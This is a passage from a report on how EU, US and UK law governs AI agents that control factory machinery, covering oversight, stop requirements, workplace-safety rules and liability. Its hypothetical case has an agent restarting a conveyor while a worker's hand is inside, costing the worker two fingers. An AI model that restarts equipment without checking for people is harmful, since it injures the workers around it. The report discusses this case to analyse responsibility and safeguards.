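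Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Having an operator who supervises the agent and can take over could satisfy it, if the operator has enough time and information to intervene. Perez objects that stop requirements like this one rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. Perez examined 40 AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

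The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, including Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation for human oversight, risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance to a response agent |
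|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New machines, including those with learned safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain products | Safety components of products such as pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery |

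For about 18 months, new machines will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on autonomy but not the additional oversight requirements. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who analysed a draft of the Omnibus, advise manufacturers to assess risks without waiting for new standards. To limit their liability, manufacturers should also consider the current state of science and technology. Until there are AI standards for machinery, they may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the corresponding requirements.

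In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital-rights network EDRi objects to moving AI in machinery out of the AI Act's general rules and calls the package a rollback of safeguards. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise duties rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Both descriptions are partly right. The Commission must reproduce most requirements for the design of high-risk AI, but its list leaves out the Act's separate duties for companies that use such AI, including assigning competent people to oversight and keeping logs for at least six months. Employers still have duties under ordinary workplace-safety law, but these are less specific about AI.

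An agent controlling the example reactor could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The reactor's pump and stirrer are machinery, but its vessel would normally be pressure equipment, which the Omnibus leaves under the AI Act. If the agent counts as a safety component of the vessel, and the vessel needs an outside assessment, Article 14 will apply directly from August 2028. The agent's control of the stirrer could come under the Machinery Regulation.

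A company can't avoid these duties by calling its agent an efficiency tool. Under the European Union's new definition, software is a safety component if it is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for automation or better performance is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can open the reactor's feed valve without any check would probably be a safety component. A company could more easily argue that an agent limited to the 36 simulated combinations of settings is not one, so tight limits may reduce the company's legal duties as well as the danger.

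The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model in an agent on the reactor's vessel could well count as such a change. This would give a company a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

### What US workplace rules already demand

The main US factory safety rules contain no special requirements for AI. Employers must follow them whether a person, a programmed rule or an agent sends the command.

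OSHA's lockout rule covers servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start could injure someone. Before restoring the machine's energy, someone must check the area and make sure everyone is clear. Push buttons and selector switches don't count as devices for cutting off energy, so pausing an agent or blocking its start command wouldn't count either.

The rule has an exception for minor, routine adjustments during production if other measures protect the worker effectively. Wiping a dusty sensor might qualify in some plants. But if an agent can restart the machine when the sensor clears, those measures must also block its restart command. OSHA's machine-guarding rule separately requires protection from hazards such as rotating parts and points where a machine could catch a hand.

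A third rule, on process safety management, applies to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, including 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of many flammable liquids or gases. If the example reactor came under this rule, the company would have to do the following before giving an agent control of the feed:

1. Record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety.
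2. Update the operating procedures and the information on the process where necessary.
3. Train the affected workers before the changed process starts.
4. Carry out a safety review before startup if the change is large enough to alter the process safety information.

The rule exempts a replacement that meets the original design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. A new version of a language model would rarely qualify, because no specification describes everything the old version would have done. A company would therefore probably have to manage each model update as a formal change.

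The written procedures must also state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. This does not forbid automatic trips, but a company can't leave emergency shutdowns to an agent alone.

If no specific rule fits, OSHA can enforce employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An agent that can restart a robot while someone is inside its work area creates a hazard that the industry has recognised for decades, so OSHA wouldn't need a new theory about AI to act against the employer.

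Congress has not created a federal system for stopping dangerous AI, according to Perez. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. State AI laws require steps such as reporting and assessment but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. In a US factory, the power to stop an agent therefore comes mainly from workplace law, company procedures and contracts.

### The British approach

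HSE applies existing health and safety law to AI. It expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including risks from cyberattacks, and to reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This sets a goal but doesn't prescribe how to meet it, so an employer may use an agent if it can justify its precautions. In a criminal case, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult if a cheap interlock would have prevented the injury.

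British rules on work equipment also generally require a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine after a stop. They exempt restarts that are part of an automatic device's normal operating cycle, such as when a packaging machine pauses between boxes. An agent that diagnoses a jam and decides to restart the line seems much less likely to be exempt.

Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances face a stricter duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The EU has a similar law, the Seveso Directive. Such a law could matter more for the example reactor than any rule about AI, because it covers the whole site and not just the machine or the software.

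### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a European factory has a packaging line from 2022. In March 2027, the factory hires an integrator, a company that connects equipment from different suppliers, to add an agent that restarts the line after stoppages. The agent uses a language model from an AI company. One night a dirty sensor stops the line, and a worker reaches past a machine guard to wipe the sensor. Its signal returns to normal, the agent restarts the conveyor, and the worker loses two fingers.

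Several companies may be responsible at once:

| Company | Why it may be responsible | What it may argue |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | It exposed the worker to a machine that could restart | The worker ignored a procedure that it properly enforced |
| Integrator | It gave the agent a start command without an adequate check for people | The factory removed a safeguard or changed the settings |
| Machine maker | The original guard or stop circuit was defective | Someone else's later change caused the danger |
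| Model supplier | The model was defective for the use it was sold for | The integrator used the model in an unsuitable way |

Workplace-safety authorities would normally look first at the employer. They would ask why a worker could reach the conveyor while it could still start, and whether staff routinely skipped lockout, as they did at Ajin. Blaming the agent wouldn't help the employer, who chose to install it and controlled the working conditions.

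The integrator may also have taken on the machine maker's duties. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a digital change is a substantial modification if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve changing the existing safety control system. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new assessment. If the factory's own engineers had added the agent, the factory could have become the manufacturer. Leaving out a necessary guard wouldn't avoid these duties, because the test is whether the change requires one.

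The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for the worker to claim compensation. The worker would have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would apply to the agent but not to the unmodified 2022 line.

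Proving a defect inside a language model could be very hard, but under the directive a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. An automatic restart with a worker's hand in the conveyor would be strong evidence of such a breach. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

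The model supplier's liability is less certain. The supplier of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product, but not if the defect came from the design of the whole product. If the model worked as described and the integrator let it start machinery without checking for people, the integrator's design looks like the main problem. The case against the supplier would be stronger if it had sold the model specifically for restarting machines.

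The EU's AI Act requires a company building a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier will provide. Since the Omnibus, this rule hasn't applied directly to AI in machinery, so a factory or integrator should put similar terms in its contract, including notice before the supplier changes the model. Contracts can divide the cost between companies, but they can't remove the worker's rights under the directive.

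An injured worker in the United States would normally receive workers' compensation without proving fault. In return, state law usually prevents the worker from suing the employer, with exceptions that vary by state. The worker could still sue the integrator, machine maker or model supplier, and those companies would probably blame each other and the employer. In Britain, an employer must normally have insurance for injury claims by its workers, and it can be liable for an injury from defective work equipment even if the defect was a supplier's fault.

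Kuntz (2026) argues in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* that responsibility rests with the business, since the technology can't be held responsible. Kuntz is an executive at Augmentir, which sells agents for factory workers, and this view also benefits suppliers. However, a supplier can be legally liable for its own product even when the employer is also at fault.

Kuntz nevertheless proposes stricter limits than any of these laws impose. Under this proposal, generative AI should not control equipment or change settings that affect people's safety, and each agent should have a named owner. In the packaging case, the owner would have had to decide beforehand whether the agent could restart the line. The owner could also have had software outside the agent record the sensor readings, the guard's position and the restart command. These records would help a court decide which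 company's mistake caused the injury.
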